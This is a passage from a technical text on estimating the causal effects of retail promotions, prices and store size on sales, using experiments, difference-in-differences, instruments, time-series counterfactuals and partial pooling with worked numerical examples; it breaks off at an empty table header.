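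*Estimating Marketing Component Effects* checks how narrowly its emails were targeted. The most narrowly targeted was a birthday greeting, which went only to customers with a birthday that month and reached about 80% of them. Ellickson and colleagues consider this harmless because the other 20% provide a comparison. That is right for customers with a birthday that month, but the data cannot show how the greeting would affect anyone else.

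Hidden confounding can exist despite good overlap, and can even produce it. If the dataset omits the buyers' reasons for running promotions, their decisions look random, and the predicted probabilities of promotion stay well away from 0 and 1.

### A placebo test with next week's promotion

Next week's promotion cannot raise this week's sales unless shoppers know about it and change their plans. A forecaster can therefore check the method and adjustment set by using them to estimate the promotion's "effect" on this week's sales, which should be roughly zero. Suppose that sales in ordinary weeks without a promotion are 108 tubs if a promotion follows and 100 if not. The extra 8 tubs may come from a two-week warm spell that the buyer expected. If so, the estimated uplift for the promoted week is probably also too high.

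The test works only for promotions that the buyers fixed before they saw this week's sales. If they promote in response to a weak week, sales before the promotion will be low, and the test will fail even when the forecaster has adjusted for everything necessary. Announcing a promotion in advance can also make the test fail, because shoppers who expect a discount put off buying. Restricting the test to weeks without a promotion also helps, since in a two-week promotion the first week's real uplift would look like an effect of the second.

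Finding no difference in sales the week before a promotion is weak evidence that the uplift estimate is unbiased. A one-week festival that coincides with the promotion raises sales in that week only, so it distorts the estimate without affecting the week before. In a small dataset, the margin of error may also be wide enough to hide a difference of 8 tubs.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

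A sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a decision, though it cannot detect one. Suppose each extra tub earns $1 and a promotion costs $20 per store, so an uplift of 30 tubs yields a $10 profit. The profit disappears if hidden demand accounts for 10 of the 30 tubs, the same error the unrecorded festival caused in the earlier example. A festival that adds 100 tubs would cause this error if it were only 10 percentage points more common in promoted weeks than in unpromoted weeks of the same season. The planner can then judge whether that pattern is plausible and compare the 10-tub error with the 60 tubs by which season distorted the raw difference.

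Aradillas Fernández and colleagues estimated a price effect of −1.13 on their sales measure for Amazon clothing, which corresponds to a demand elasticity of about −1.9. They then calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to move the upper end of the elasticity's margin of error to −1, above which a price cut no longer raises revenue. In the worst case, where the confounder's influences on price and sales are perfectly correlated, it would have to explain about 13% of the variation in sales that the model leaves unexplained, and roughly the same share for price. If the correlation were only 0.2, it would have to explain 50%.

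To judge whether 13% is a lot, they removed the product photos and attributes from the model and measured how much explanatory power it lost. A hidden confounder would have to be about 20 times as strong as that information to reach the threshold. However, this is a weak comparison because photos and attributes stay the same from week to week. The analysis already used changes over time, so removing them raised the unexplained variation in sales by only 0.17%. A promotion that cuts the price and also moves the product up Amazon's search results could be far more than 20 times as strong as the photos and attributes. The model explained only about 13% of the weekly changes in sales rank, so such causes could account for much of the rest.

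## Using experiments and accidental variation

Adjustment, fixed effects and double machine learning cannot remove the bias from a local festival that the planner knows about but that is missing from the data. The forecaster needs promotions that happened for reasons unrelated to demand. A chain can create them by assigning promotions at random, or the forecaster can look for ones caused by outside events.

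### Randomising across stores

If a coin toss decides which stores run a promotion, the toss is the promotion's only cause, so every other arrow into the promotion disappears from the graph, including the one from the festival. Festivals still take place, but on average they are as common in promoted stores as in the others, so the raw difference in sales between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the promotion's effect.

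The chain can randomize a shelf price by store, but if the promotion includes a flyer that reaches a whole city, all the city's stores have to run it together, so the chain has to randomize by city. A discount in one store may also draw shoppers from a nearby store without the discount. The test then overstates the uplift, because it compares a store that gained those sales with one that lost them.

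Weekly sales from the same store are not independent, because a store on a good site sells well every week. Suppose stores' usual ice-cream sales have a standard deviation of 30 tubs, and each store's weekly sales vary around its usual level with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging over eight weeks shrinks only the weekly variation, so the variance of a store's average is 30² + 20² ÷ 8 = 950. An analyst who treats the eight weeks as independent observations divides both variances by eight and gets 162.5.

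The difference matters when the chain decides how many stores to include. A common rule for the number of stores in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × V ÷ δ²

where V is the variance of each store's result and δ is the smallest uplift worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting such an uplift at the usual 5% significance level. To detect 10 tubs, the chain needs 16 × 950 ÷ 100 = 152 stores in each group. The analyst with the wrong variance would ask for 26.

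The chain needs far fewer stores if it measures each store's change from the eight weeks before the test, because this removes the permanent differences between stores. The variance of the change is 2 × 20² ÷ 8 = 100, so 16 stores per group are enough. Real tests need more, because a store's usual sales can shift when a rival closes or a road reopens. The chain can measure these shifts by calculating the same change for a past period in which it altered nothing.

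Switching the promotion on and off within a store also removes permanent differences between stores, but the effect of one week can carry over into the next. Suppose a promotion adds 30 tubs to the usual 100, and shoppers with full freezers buy 10 fewer the week after. A store that alternates sells 130 tubs in each promoted week and 90 in each unpromoted one, which suggests an uplift of 40. Deciding by coin toss each week gives the correct uplift of 30 on average, but the chain's net gain from each promotion is only 20 tubs once the following week is counted. Leaving a gap between periods, or measuring the effect of last week's promotion separately, avoids confusing these figures.

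### The Dominick's experiments

The University of Chicago's business school and the supermarket chain Dominick's ran randomised experiments from 1989 to 1994 in more than 25 product categories across about 100 stores, according to the Kilts Center for Marketing's *Dominick's Data Manual* (2013). Stephen Hoch, Xavier Drèze and Mary Purk published the results of the main pricing tests in 1994.

*Comparison with Experimental Results*, the transcript of a talk, describes a pricing experiment at Dominick's, a chain whose sales the speaker had modelled. Dominick's randomly assigned its stores to three equal groups. For 16 weeks, one group raised prices by 8%, another lowered them by 8%, and the third left them unchanged. The stores that raised prices sold as many units as the unchanged stores and made 11% more profit. The stores that lowered prices sold 3% more units, which implies an elasticity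 of about −0.4. The speaker's model, which used about 120 weeks of sales records, had estimated the elasticity of a whole category at roughly −0.5 to −0.8 and predicted that higher prices would increase profit by 20%.

The average price rise was probably much smaller than 8%. The speaker mentions that the stores kept some promotions and did not raise all prices uniformly. On a gross margin of 25%, an 8% rise with no loss of volume would have increased gross profit by 32%, so a gain of 11% corresponds to an average rise of about 3%. Even at an elasticity of −0.8, that would reduce volume by only about 2%. Based on the ice-cream figures above, a test with 30 stores per group and 16 weeks before and during the test would have a margin of error of about 4%, so such a loss could go unnoticed.

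An audience member objected that shoppers might take longer than 16 weeks to notice higher prices and move to another chain. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) report in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* that Hoch and colleagues also held prices for more than 40 weeks and found much the same response. They give the 1994 price elasticities for whole categories as −0.33 from the experiment and −1.06 from ordinary sales records. A 10% price cut would therefore raise category sales by 3.5% based on the experiment and 12% based on the records.

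### A larger test with random prices

Bray and colleagues analysed a newer experiment at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. It covered 409 products in nine categories, including cheese, pasta and facial tissue. From July 2019, a pricing company set the regular prices of these products in 82 stores. At each review, usually weekly, the company either kept a product's price or multiplied it by a random number between about 0.8 and 1.2, separately for each store. Over 35 weeks this produced 389,890 random prices. Another 34 stores, in a different market, continued to price as usual.

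| Average elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 82 test stores | −2.05 (usual prices) | −0.34 (random prices) |
| 34 control stores | −1.63 (usual prices) | −1.97 (usual prices) |

A 20% price cut raises sales by about 8% at an elasticity of −0.34 and by about 55% at −1.97. Bray and colleagues also found that prices from the previous six weeks had a negligible effect on current sales.

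One likely reason for the gap is that 93% of the chain's usual price changes were temporary promotions. A store that cuts a price may also move the product to eye level. Sales records don't show the move, so the estimated price effect would include its effect on sales. When Bray and colleagues controlled for promotion status, the control stores' elasticity during the experiment shrank to about −1.1, compared with −0.32 in the test stores. Differences in shelf position during promotions can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also remained when the usual price changes included only changes in the regular price.

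The reviews in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* question the experimental figure instead. Lars Roemheld, one of the two reviewers, notes that at an elasticity of −0.34 the chain could raise its prices by 20%, lose 7% of its volume and take in 12% more revenue. This would lift a grocery chain's net margin from the usual 2–3% to perhaps 13–15%, so a chain would presumably have done it already if it were possible. Roemheld suggests that shoppers may not have noticed random price changes without promotional signs, or that low prices may have emptied some shelves, hiding part of the response.

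Bray and colleagues offer a possible answer to the profit puzzle. A shopper who dislikes one price may do the whole weekly shop elsewhere, so the loss appears in other products' sales and not in that product's elasticity. But a low response is still surprising for single products. Shoppers can switch between brands of cheese more easily than they can give up cheese, yet the estimate is about the same as the one for whole categories at Dominick's. The other reviewer, who is anonymous, argues that elasticity may differ between price levels, so random and usual prices need not give the same figure. Bray and colleagues had estimated the response separately for prices above and below the usual level and found a large gap for both. They later changed "cannot reproduce" in the title to "does not reproduce".

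For a planner, the dispute is also about what the experiment randomised, which was price without the flyer, sign or display that usually accompanies a promotion. That makes −0.34 the wrong input for forecasting a promotion that has all three. A chain that wants that forecast should randomise the price cut, flyer, sign and display together.

### Comparing states on the same date

Most forecasters have to work with changes that nobody randomised. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that something affected with the change in a group that it did not affect. M5 allows such a comparison because its three states pay out SNAP food benefits on different days. The organisers describe the SNAP flag as marking days when stores allow SNAP purchases, but the flagged dates match the states' payment schedules, and recipients can spend the money on any day. Makridakis and colleagues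 mention in a footnote that many states spread payments over ten days of the month and pay a tenth of recipients on each. The M5 calendar has these dates:

| State | SNAP dates in every month |
|---|---|
| California | 1 to 10 |
| Texas | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 |
| Wisconsin | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 |

All three states pay on the 3rd, 5th, 6th and 9th, and none pays after the 15th. The other 11 dates allow a comparison between states on the same day. On the 13th, for example, Texas pays and Wisconsin does not, and on the 16th neither does. Suppose that, averaged over all 65 months in the data, Texas stores sell 2,300 food items each on the 13th and 2,000 on the 16th, while Wisconsin stores sell 2,200 and 2,100. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

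- change in Texas: 2,300 − 2,000 = 300
- change in Wisconsin: 2,200 − 2,100 = 100
- difference between the changes: 300 − 100 = 200 items

The Wisconsin figure estimates how much more people buy on the 13th than on the 16th for reasons other than SNAP, such as having more of their pay left. Subtracting it leaves 200 items as the effect of a SNAP payment day in Texas. A regression can use all the dates at once:

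log(food sales) = store effect + date effect + θ × SNAP day

The method assumes common date effects: without SNAP, each date would raise or lower sales in all three states by the same percentage. A snowstorm in Wisconsin breaks this assumption for a day, but over 65 months such events should mostly average out. Lasting differences are a bigger problem. For example, if Texan employers tend to pay wages on the 13th, the estimated effect of SNAP would include their employees' extra shopping.

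Spending also spreads over several days. On the 4th only California pays, but Texans who received their benefits on the 3rd may still be shopping, which makes the difference in sales between the states too small. Adding flags for payments one, two and three days earlier reduces this error. The ten stores follow only three payment schedules, so the regression's standard error will be too small if it treats each store's sales as independent.

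M5 includes household goods, which shoppers can't buy with SNAP benefits, so they can serve as a check. If the same regression on household goods gives a θ as large as the one for food, something other than SNAP probably differs between the states on those dates. A small increase in household goods sales would be less worrying, since people who come to buy food may also pick up washing powder.

The estimate of θ does not measure the effect of a price cut, because a SNAP payment gives some households more money to spend but does not make any product cheaper. If a store in California runs a food promotion from the 1st to the 7th, though, part of its extra sales comes from SNAP, and the forecaster can use the estimate to include that part in the baseline before calculating the uplift.

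Difference-in-differences can estimate the effect of a price cut if Walmart made one in Texas and not in Wisconsin. However, Walmart's buyers may have chosen Texas because they expected demand there to rise, and the method would then count that rise as an effect of the lower price. State governments, by contrast, set SNAP dates without regard to ice-cream sales.

### Instruments for price

Supplier funding can serve as an instrument, though it does not belong in the adjustment set. An instrument is a variable that changes the price or promotion, affects sales only through that change, and is unrelated to hidden demand. In the retail graph, supplier funding meets these conditions once the forecaster holds season fixed.

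Suppose that, in ordinary weeks, the chain promotes ice cream in 50% of the weeks when the maker offers funding and in 20% of the weeks when it does not. Average sales are 115 tubs in weeks with funding and 106 in weeks without it. Funding therefore raises the share of promoted weeks by 0.3 and sales by 9 tubs, so each extra promotion adds 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 tubs. Festivals are equally common in weeks with and without funding, so their effects cancel out, even though the buyers schedule promotions around them.

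The estimate is wrong if the instrument affects sales other than through promotions. If the maker also advertises on television when it funds a promotion, and the advertising adds 3 tubs a week, the estimate becomes 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40. Dividing by 0.3 turns an error of 3 tubs into one of 10, and the weaker the instrument's effect on promotions, the larger the error. The estimate also applies only to promotions that ran because of the funding. Promotions that buyers would have run anyway, perhaps because they expected a strong week, may have a different uplift.

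Economists often use costs as instruments for price. A rise in the wholesale price of butter raises its price in shops but doesn't directly change how much people want. But it also raises prices at rival stores, which keeps some shoppers from leaving, so sales fall less than if one chain raised its price alone. Another problem is that many retailers barely change their prices when costs change. Bray and colleagues tested national producer price indices as instruments for 409 products. They found a reasonably strong relationship with the shelf price, in the expected direction, for only 11. Using the wholesale prices the chain paid, they found one for 35.

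Prices of the same product in other cities are a much stronger instrument, used on the reasoning that they share its costs but not its local festivals. Bray and colleagues used the most common price in the chain's stores more than 20 miles away. For the typical product, it explained 82% of the variation in the local price, but the estimated elasticity hardly moved towards the experimental one. The chain charged nearly the same price everywhere, so the distant price mostly reflected the chain's promotion calendar. If that calendar follows demand shared by all the stores, such as from summer or a television campaign, the instrument has the same confounding as the local price. Using last week's price as the instrument did no better, perhaps because buyers can foresee seasonal demand more than a week ahead.

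Most of these instruments gave elasticities more negative than −1, as economists expect from simple pricing theory, because a retailer facing a weaker response would gain by raising its price until the response grew stronger. Bray and colleagues suspect that researchers who found a valid instrument would have discarded it because its estimate looked wrong. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they add controls until the sign looks right. If Roemheld is right about the experimental figure, though, the true elasticity may lie between the two estimates, which would make the instruments' error smaller.

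### Forecasting what would have happened

Sometimes there is no comparison group, such as when a chain cuts a price in every store on the same day. The forecaster can then fit a model to sales before the cut, forecast the following months as if nothing had changed, and subtract the forecast from actual sales. Kay Brodersen and colleagues published a widely used version of this approach, called CausalImpact, in 2015. It models sales as a sum of parts such as trend and seasonality, and can also use series that the price cut did not affect, such as sales in other categories. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of probable values for what sales would have been without the cut.

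Menchetti (2021), in *Causal Inference in Time Series Settings under the Rubin Causal Model*, developed a similar method, C-ARIMA, which forecasts with a standard ARIMA model. She compared it with the older method of fitting one model to the whole period, with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the change takes place. The older method can represent only a single, permanent jump in sales. In 1,000 simulated series where sales did jump by 10% and stay there, it was more accurate. Its error after one month averaged 12% of the true effect, compared with 42% for C-ARIMA. When the effect rose and fell over time, the errors after three months were 61% for the older method and 14% for C-ARIMA. In that case, the older method's 95% intervals almost never contained the true effect, while C-ARIMA's did about 94% of the time.

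Menchetti then applied both methods to an Italian supermarket chain, which permanently cut the prices of 11 of its own-brand cookies by between 3.5% and 23.2% on 4 October 2018. The models used daily sales from September 2017 onward, the day of the week, public holidays and the price. For the months after the cut, C-ARIMA used the last price before it, because the forecast was meant to show what sales would have been without the cut.

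The table gives the estimated average effect on daily sales for four of the cookies.

| Cookie | C-ARIMA, first month | C-ARIMA, first six months | Older method, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2% | +12% | −6% |
| 6 | +27% | +45% | +26% |
| 7 | +73% | +35% | +116% |
| 10 | +93% | +39% | +134% |

For cookies 7 and 10, the effect was largest in the first month, so it was not a permanent jump, and C-ARIMA is probably closer to the truth. Over six months, C-ARIMA's estimates for the 11 cookies ranged from 12% to 45%. At the 10% significance level, Menchetti reports a significant increase for 8 of them after one month, 10 after three months and all 11 after six. At the more usual 5% level, the counts are 7, 8 and 10.

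The forecast cannot separate the effect of the price cut from the effects of anything else that changed after 4 October. The earlier data covered about 13 months, so each season appeared only once, which was too little to estimate how much cookie sales usually rise in winter. As a partial check, Menchetti ran the same analysis on ten similar cookies from other makers, whose prices the chain had not cut as part of the policy. Over six months, only one had a significant increase and two had significant decreases, which counts against a general boom in cookies. But for several of the ten, the margins of error were too wide to rule out a rise of 30% or more.

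Holding the price at its last value before the cut may also exaggerate the effect. The chain had regularly run temporary promotions on these cookies and would probably have continued without the permanent cut. The forecast leaves those promotions out, so it is likely too low, which makes the estimated gain too large. A better forecast would include the old promotion calendar, if the chain had kept a plan for those months.

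## Handling store size and location

The 100 store-weeks of ice-cream sales gave every store the same uplift. Real stores differ in size and location, and a planner may use these differences for separate purposes:

- to forecast how much a store will sell, in which case size is a predictor
- to decide whether to extend a store or build a larger one, in which case size is a cause
- to decide which stores should run a promotion, in which case size may change how well the promotion works

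Prediction is the least demanding use of store size, since floor space helps to forecast sales even if large stores sell more only because they are on good sites. Fildes and colleagues describe how chains forecast turnover at a proposed site by fitting a regression to existing stores, with inputs such as size, parking, average income and competitors. One such model accounted for about 80% of store turnover at several large British retailers. But in a study of English grocery stores, a regression that fitted existing stores well was not enough to predict turnover at new sites.

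### Changing the size of a store

A planner who wants to extend a store needs E[sales | do(store size)]. Chains build large stores where they expect high demand, so location confounds the effect of size on sales. Suppose a store with twice the floor space of another typically has 1.5 times as many households nearby. If the extra space alone raises sales by 30% and the extra households alone raise them by 40%, the larger store sells 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 times as much. If a chain doubles a store's size based on this comparison, it will expect 82% more sales but get 30% more, because the extension adds no households nearby.

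Adjusting for the number of nearby households removes this error, but adding other controls can change what the regression estimates. Cheshire, Hilber and Kaplanis (2012), in *Land Use Regulation and Productivity*, regressed sales at 357 stores of a British supermarket chain on floor space, staff numbers, opening hours, nearby competitors and the population within ten minutes' drive. They found that larger stores sold more. Staff numbers are a mediator because a larger store usually employs more people, so the regression estimates how much more a store would sell with extra space and the same staff. This suits a study of productivity, but a chain that would hire more people when it extends a store needs an estimate that includes their effect on sales.

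The intervention also has to refer to a specific building project. Cheshire and colleagues note that retailers expect a mezzanine floor to sell less per square foot than the ground floor. Their own estimates are consistent with this, though not all are statistically significant.

### Total and direct effects

Li writes that do(store size) isolates the effect of size "while holding other factors constant". The total effect, though, includes any extra promotions that a larger store runs:

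total effect = E[S | do(size = large)] − E[S | do(size = small)]

The direct effect fixes the promotion setting p as well:

direct effect = E[S | do(size = large, P = p)] − E[S | do(size = small, P = p)]

Suppose that, after adjustment for location, a chain's stores sell these numbers of tubs a week:

| | Small store | Large store |
|---|---|---|
| Without a promotion | 100 | 120 |
| With a promotion | 130 | 160 |
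| Share of weeks with a promotion | 20% | 50% |
| Average over all weeks | 106 | 140 |

The total effect of size is 34 tubs. The direct effect is 20 tubs in weeks without a promotion and 30 in weeks with one, because promotions work better in the large store. If the extended store kept the small store's calendar, with promotions in 20% of weeks, it would sell 128 tubs on average, 22 more than before. The other 12 tubs of the total effect come from promoting more often.

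The chain should use the total effect if its buyers will plan promotions for the extended store as they do for other large stores. If every store follows the same promotion calendar, it should use the direct effect with promotions fixed to that calendar.

Estimating the direct effect of store size on sales takes more data. Promotion is a collider on the path size → promotion ← season → sales, so holding promotion fixed opens that path, and the forecaster has to adjust for season too. Leftover stock is harder to handle, because it depends on store size and affects both promotions and sales. The forecaster then needs the g-formula, as with a promotion that runs for several weeks.

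### Why M5 and store fixed effects cannot give the answer

A regression with a fixed effect for each store cannot estimate the effect of size if no store changes size. In

log q = u_s + b log(size_s) + other terms

we can add 1 to b and subtract log(size_s) from each store's constant u_s, and every prediction stays the same. The data therefore cannot favour one value of b over another. The regression can still estimate whether promotions work better in large stores, because promotions come and go within each store.

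Without store fixed effects, the forecaster has to estimate the effect of store size by comparing M5's ten stores with one another. Each of the three states needs its own sales average, because stores in Texas and Wisconsin differ in more than size. Suppose Walmart published the stores' floor areas, and that within a state floor space varied by about 25% between stores and sales varied by as much for other reasons. If the best estimate were that 10% more space brings 5% more sales, the 95% interval would run from about 4% fewer sales to 14% more. Five years of daily records for 3,049 products would not narrow it much, because they all come from the same ten stores. Adjusting for nearby households, incomes and competitors would widen it.

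### Finding stores whose size changed

An extension changes a store's size but not its location, so the forecaster can estimate the effect of size using difference-in-differences, with similar stores that the chain did not extend as the comparison group. Chains tend to extend stores where they expect growth, so a better comparison group would be stores whose extensions the local authority delayed or refused. The forecaster can use the same method for refits by leaving out the weeks when building work closed part of the store.

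Changes in planning law may also help to estimate how store size affects sales. In 1996 England introduced strict "Town Centre First" rules, which made it very hard to build large stores out of town. *Regulation and UK Retailing Productivity* reports that median store size in large UK supermarket chains fell from 75 employees to 56 between 1997/98 and 2002/03, and links this to the rules. A forecaster might use the rules as an instrument for store size, since the government did not set them according to any one store's sales.

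The rules are not a valid instrument for store size because they also changed where chains built. Cheshire and colleagues compared English stores with those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where planners were more flexible. English stores that opened after the rules tightened sold about 10% less than expected for their floor space, staff and local population. Using the rules as an instrument would attribute this loss to size, when it probably came from less convenient sites. The published version of the study, *Land use regulation and productivity* (2015), estimates that the rules reduced a representative new store's output by 32%.

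The rules applied to new developments. In a sample of local authorities, applications for food-store extensions rose nearly fivefold in 1997 and 1998. Those extensions would have helped estimate the effect of size, but Cheshire and colleagues had only one year of sales data and could not compare stores before and after they were extended.

Store openings raise another problem, because a new or larger store takes sales from its neighbours. Fildes and colleagues describe the spatial interaction model, which many retailers use to choose sites. It predicts the spending that store j receives from neighbourhood i:

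S_ij = O_i × W_j exp(−bC_ij) ÷ Σ_k W_k exp(−bC_ik)

O_i is the neighbourhood's total spending, W_j is the store's attractiveness, C_ij is the travel time, and b measures how strongly travel time deters shoppers. The sum covers all the stores that shoppers could choose. Suppose two equally attractive stores, equally far away, share $100,000 a week. If an extension makes one of them 50% more attractive, its share rises from 50% to 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%, so its sales grow by 20%. If both stores belong to the same chain, the chain's total sales don't change.

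The model can forecast the effect of extending a store only if the forecaster knows how much floor space adds to attractiveness. Comparing hundreds of stores with good catchment data can help. For example, *Measuring Competition in Spatial Retail* combines a census of grocery stores with the characteristics of local shoppers and finds that distance, store format and differences between shoppers shape competition. But the comparison may be biased if a chain's property team chose a large site because of something no dataset records, such as a planned housing estate.

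### Which stores respond most to a price cut

A planner who wants to know where a promotion will work best does not need to know the causal effect of store size. Suppose a promotion adds 40 tubs in large stores and 30 in small ones. The extra 10 may come from more display space, or from suburban shoppers with bigger freezers. Either way, the large stores are the better place for the next promotion, provided the forecaster has adjusted for the reasons behind past promotions in both groups. The cause of the difference matters only if the chain wants to predict whether extending a small store would raise its uplift to 40.

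Hoch, Kim and colleagues (1995), in *Determinants of Store-Level Price Elasticity*, estimated price elasticities for 18 product categories in each of 83 Dominick's supermarkets, the chain that also ran the price experiments. They then tried to explain the differences between stores with 11 variables describing each store's shoppers and competitors. *Sources of Data*, which documents a study of orange juice at the same 83 stores, lists 11 variables of this kind:

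- seven describe the people in the store's trading area: age, education, ethnicity, family size, income, house values and the share of women who work
- four describe competition: the distance to warehouse stores and to other supermarkets, and how much each sells relative to the Dominick's store

The 11 variables explained 67% of the variation in price response on average. Eleven random variables would explain about 13% of the variation among 83 stores by chance, so most of the relationship is probably real. Shoppers' characteristics mattered much more than competition, but Dominick's based its pricing zones on competition. According to *Category-level Pricing Strategies*, it put stores close to a warehouse competitor in the low-price zone, and the zones raised expected profits by only 0.86% compared with uniform prices.

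*Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) found a similar pattern in 9,415 American food stores. Sales responded less to price in stores with richer shoppers and more in stores with more competitors nearby, and income was the strongest predictor of the response. Within a typical chain, the price elasticity was −2.81 for a store near the most responsive end and −2.22 for one near the least responsive end. At those elasticities, a 20% price cut raises unit sales by 87% and 64%, respectively.

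Estimates for single brands are much less certain. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated elasticities for 2,000 brands store by store. For the median brand, only 7.5% of a chain's stores in a local market had an elasticity distinguishable from the chain's average there, and about 5% would appear different by chance. The figure was 11.6% for the 250 largest brands.

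These results are compatible. DellaVigna and Gentzkow averaged each store's response over many products, which cancels much of the noise, and compared stores across a chain's whole territory. Hitsch and colleagues looked at one brand at a time among stores in the same area. A planner can therefore learn which stores are generally price-sensitive, but three years of sales data will seldom show that one store responds unusually strongly to one brand of ice cream.

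Both studies relied on the chains' usual prices. In the experiment by Bray and colleagues, usual prices gave much steeper elasticities than random prices. Hitsch and colleagues note that comparisons between stores can be valid despite such a bias if it is about the same in every store. In that case, the ranking of stores is more trustworthy than the 87% and 64% figures.

### When all stores charge the same price

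Most large American chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of a discount by comparing stores that had it with stores that did not. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that a typical chain's least price-sensitive stores should charge about 17% more than its most sensitive ones, but the actual difference was 0.4%. They estimate that the median chain loses $16 million a year in profit as a result. Managers and consultants mostly attributed uniform pricing to inertia or to fear of annoying customers.

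Promotions are just as uniform across a chain's local stores. Hitsch and colleagues found that a store's probability of promoting a product rose almost one for one with the share of the chain's other local stores promoting it. Week effects would therefore absorb most of a promotion's effect.

The forecaster can still learn how a promotion's effect differs between stores. Suppose that in a promoted week sales rise by 40 tubs in store A and 25 in store B, and that warm weather accounts for 10 tubs in each. The true uplifts are 30 and 15. A forecaster who ignores the weather overestimates both uplifts but correctly estimates the difference between them as 15 tubs. That difference would also be wrong if warm weather raised sales more in store A, for example because it is near a beach.

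Even the small price differences between stores in sales records may not be real. DellaVigna and Gentzkow used data that give the average price customers paid in a week, which is revenue divided by units sold. Suppose every store cuts a tub from $5 to $4 on Wednesday. A store that sells 40% of its weekly units before the cut records an average price of $4.40, while a store with more price-sensitive shoppers sells only 20% before the cut and records $4.20. A regression across stores would treat the lower price as a cause of the stronger response, when it is actually a result. For one grocer with more detailed records, correcting for coupons and the timing of price changes raised the share of matching prices between pairs of stores from 47.5% to 81.4%.

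Uniform pricing also helps because a local festival cannot prompt a promotion that the chain runs everywhere. The arrow from local festivals to promotions in the retail graph therefore becomes weak or disappears, but season remains a confounder.

Mergers sometimes change prices in individual stores. DellaVigna and Gentzkow followed 114 stores that moved from one chain to another and found that their prices switched sharply to those of the new owner. Stores whose sales responded most to these lasting price changes also tended to respond most to weekly ones.

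### Estimating the effect in a store with little history

A store that opened nine weeks ago has too few sales to support its own estimate, and the chain's average ignores whatever is different about it. Partial pooling combines the two:

pooled estimate = w × store's own estimate + (1 − w) × chain average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + se²)

Here se is the standard error of the store's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across stores. The forecaster can estimate τ from the stores with longer histories. If their estimated uplifts have a standard deviation of 10 tubs and a typical standard error of 6, then τ² = 10² − 6² = 64, and τ is 8.

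Suppose the chain's average uplift is 30 tubs. The new store has had two promoted and seven unpromoted weeks, all in ordinary season, and averaged 60 more tubs a week when promoted. With a weekly standard deviation of 20 tubs, the standard error of that difference is 20 × √(1/2 + 1/7), or about 16. The table compares the new store with an older one that has the same estimate from 50 promoted and 100 unpromoted weeks.

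| Store | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 16 | 0.20 | 36 |
| Old | 60 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 55 |

Most of the new store's apparent advantage is probably luck, so the planner should expect about 36 extra tubs. DellaVigna and Gentzkow pooled their elasticities in this way, and Hitsch and colleagues used a Bayesian version that analytics companies have sold to retailers since the early 2000s.

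Store attributes improve the estimate by providing a better average to combine with the store's own result. Suppose stores with similar shoppers average an uplift of 40 tubs, and attributes explain two thirds of the variation between stores, about as much as at Dominick's. The remaining between-store variance, τ², is about 21, so the new store's own result gets a weight of only 0.08, and the pooled estimate is about 42 tubs.

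Pooling reduces noise but not bias. If season has inflated the chain's average, the estimate for every new store will be inflated too. Pooling also makes a chain's stores look more alike than they do in the raw data, so pooled estimates are poor evidence that those stores respond alike. When Hitsch and colleagues pooled each store towards its own chain's average instead of a national one, the share of variation in elasticities explained by chain rose from 23.5% to 51.0%.

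### Carrying an estimate over to a new store

A store that has not opened yet has no estimate of its own, so w is zero and the planner has to use the uplift from existing stores of the same kind. This works under three conditions:

- The promotion is the same action. If past promotions included a freezer display, the new store needs room for one.
- The chain already has stores like the new one. Suburban stores give little guidance for its first shop in a railway station.
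- Nothing unrecorded makes the new store respond differently. If the chain chose the site because a university is opening next door, stores with the same size and average income may be a poor match.

The planner also has to decide whether to transfer the uplift in tubs or as a percentage. If a promotion adds 30 tubs in a store that normally sells 100, a store that normally sells 200 might gain 30 tubs or 60. The planner can check in existing stores whether the uplift grows with normal sales, and use whichever measure varies less across them.

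The new store's baseline is also uncertain. Fildes and colleagues warn that chains tend to build on the sites with the highest forecasts, and some of those forecasts are high only by chance. The pooling formula corrects for this too. If the true potential of candidate sites varies by 10% and the forecasts have errors of the same size, w is one half, so a site with a forecast 20% above average should sell about 10% above average. Sales in the first months may not show whether the corrected forecast is right, because new stores take time to settle. Cheshire and colleagues assumed that a store needed about two years to reach full efficiency.

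## When promotions move sales between weeks, products and shelves

The uplift of 30 tubs in the 100 store-weeks measures extra sales of one ice cream, in one store, in one week. It equals the chain's gain only if the promotion changes no other sales, an assumption that statisticians call no interference. Shoppers violate this assumption when they buy the ice cream this week instead of next, or buy chocolate instead of vanilla. The count can also be too low if the store runs out of tubs.

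### Sales borrowed from other weeks

The retail graph already has an arrow from last week's promotion to this week's sales, but a shopper who buys three discounted tubs may not need another for a month, so the graph also needs arrows from promotions two or more weeks back. Shoppers may also delay buying when they expect a discount. A future promotion can't affect this week's sales directly, so the graph needs a new variable for the promotion shoppers expect. Past promotions and advance advertising affect this expectation, which in turn affects this week's sales.

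Suppose a promotion adds 30 tubs to the usual 100, but sales are 3 tubs below normal the week before, 8 below the week after and 4 below the week after that. The gross uplift is 30 tubs, and the net uplift is 30 − 3 − 8 − 4 = 15. With the earlier figures of $1 earned per tub and a cost of $20 per store, a planner who counts the gross uplift expects a profit of $10 per store, but the chain loses $5.

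Hewage, Perera and Bandara (*Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail*, 2025) studied 156 weeks of sales of 55 products in 75 stores of an American retailer. The first three columns of the table give average weekly sales per product and store, in units. The other columns are simple differences. The last two show how much of the uplift remains if the dip lasts one or two weeks, the period when earlier research found the dip most noticeable.

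| Category | Normal week | Promoted week | Week after | Gross uplift | Net, one-week dip | Net, two-week dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
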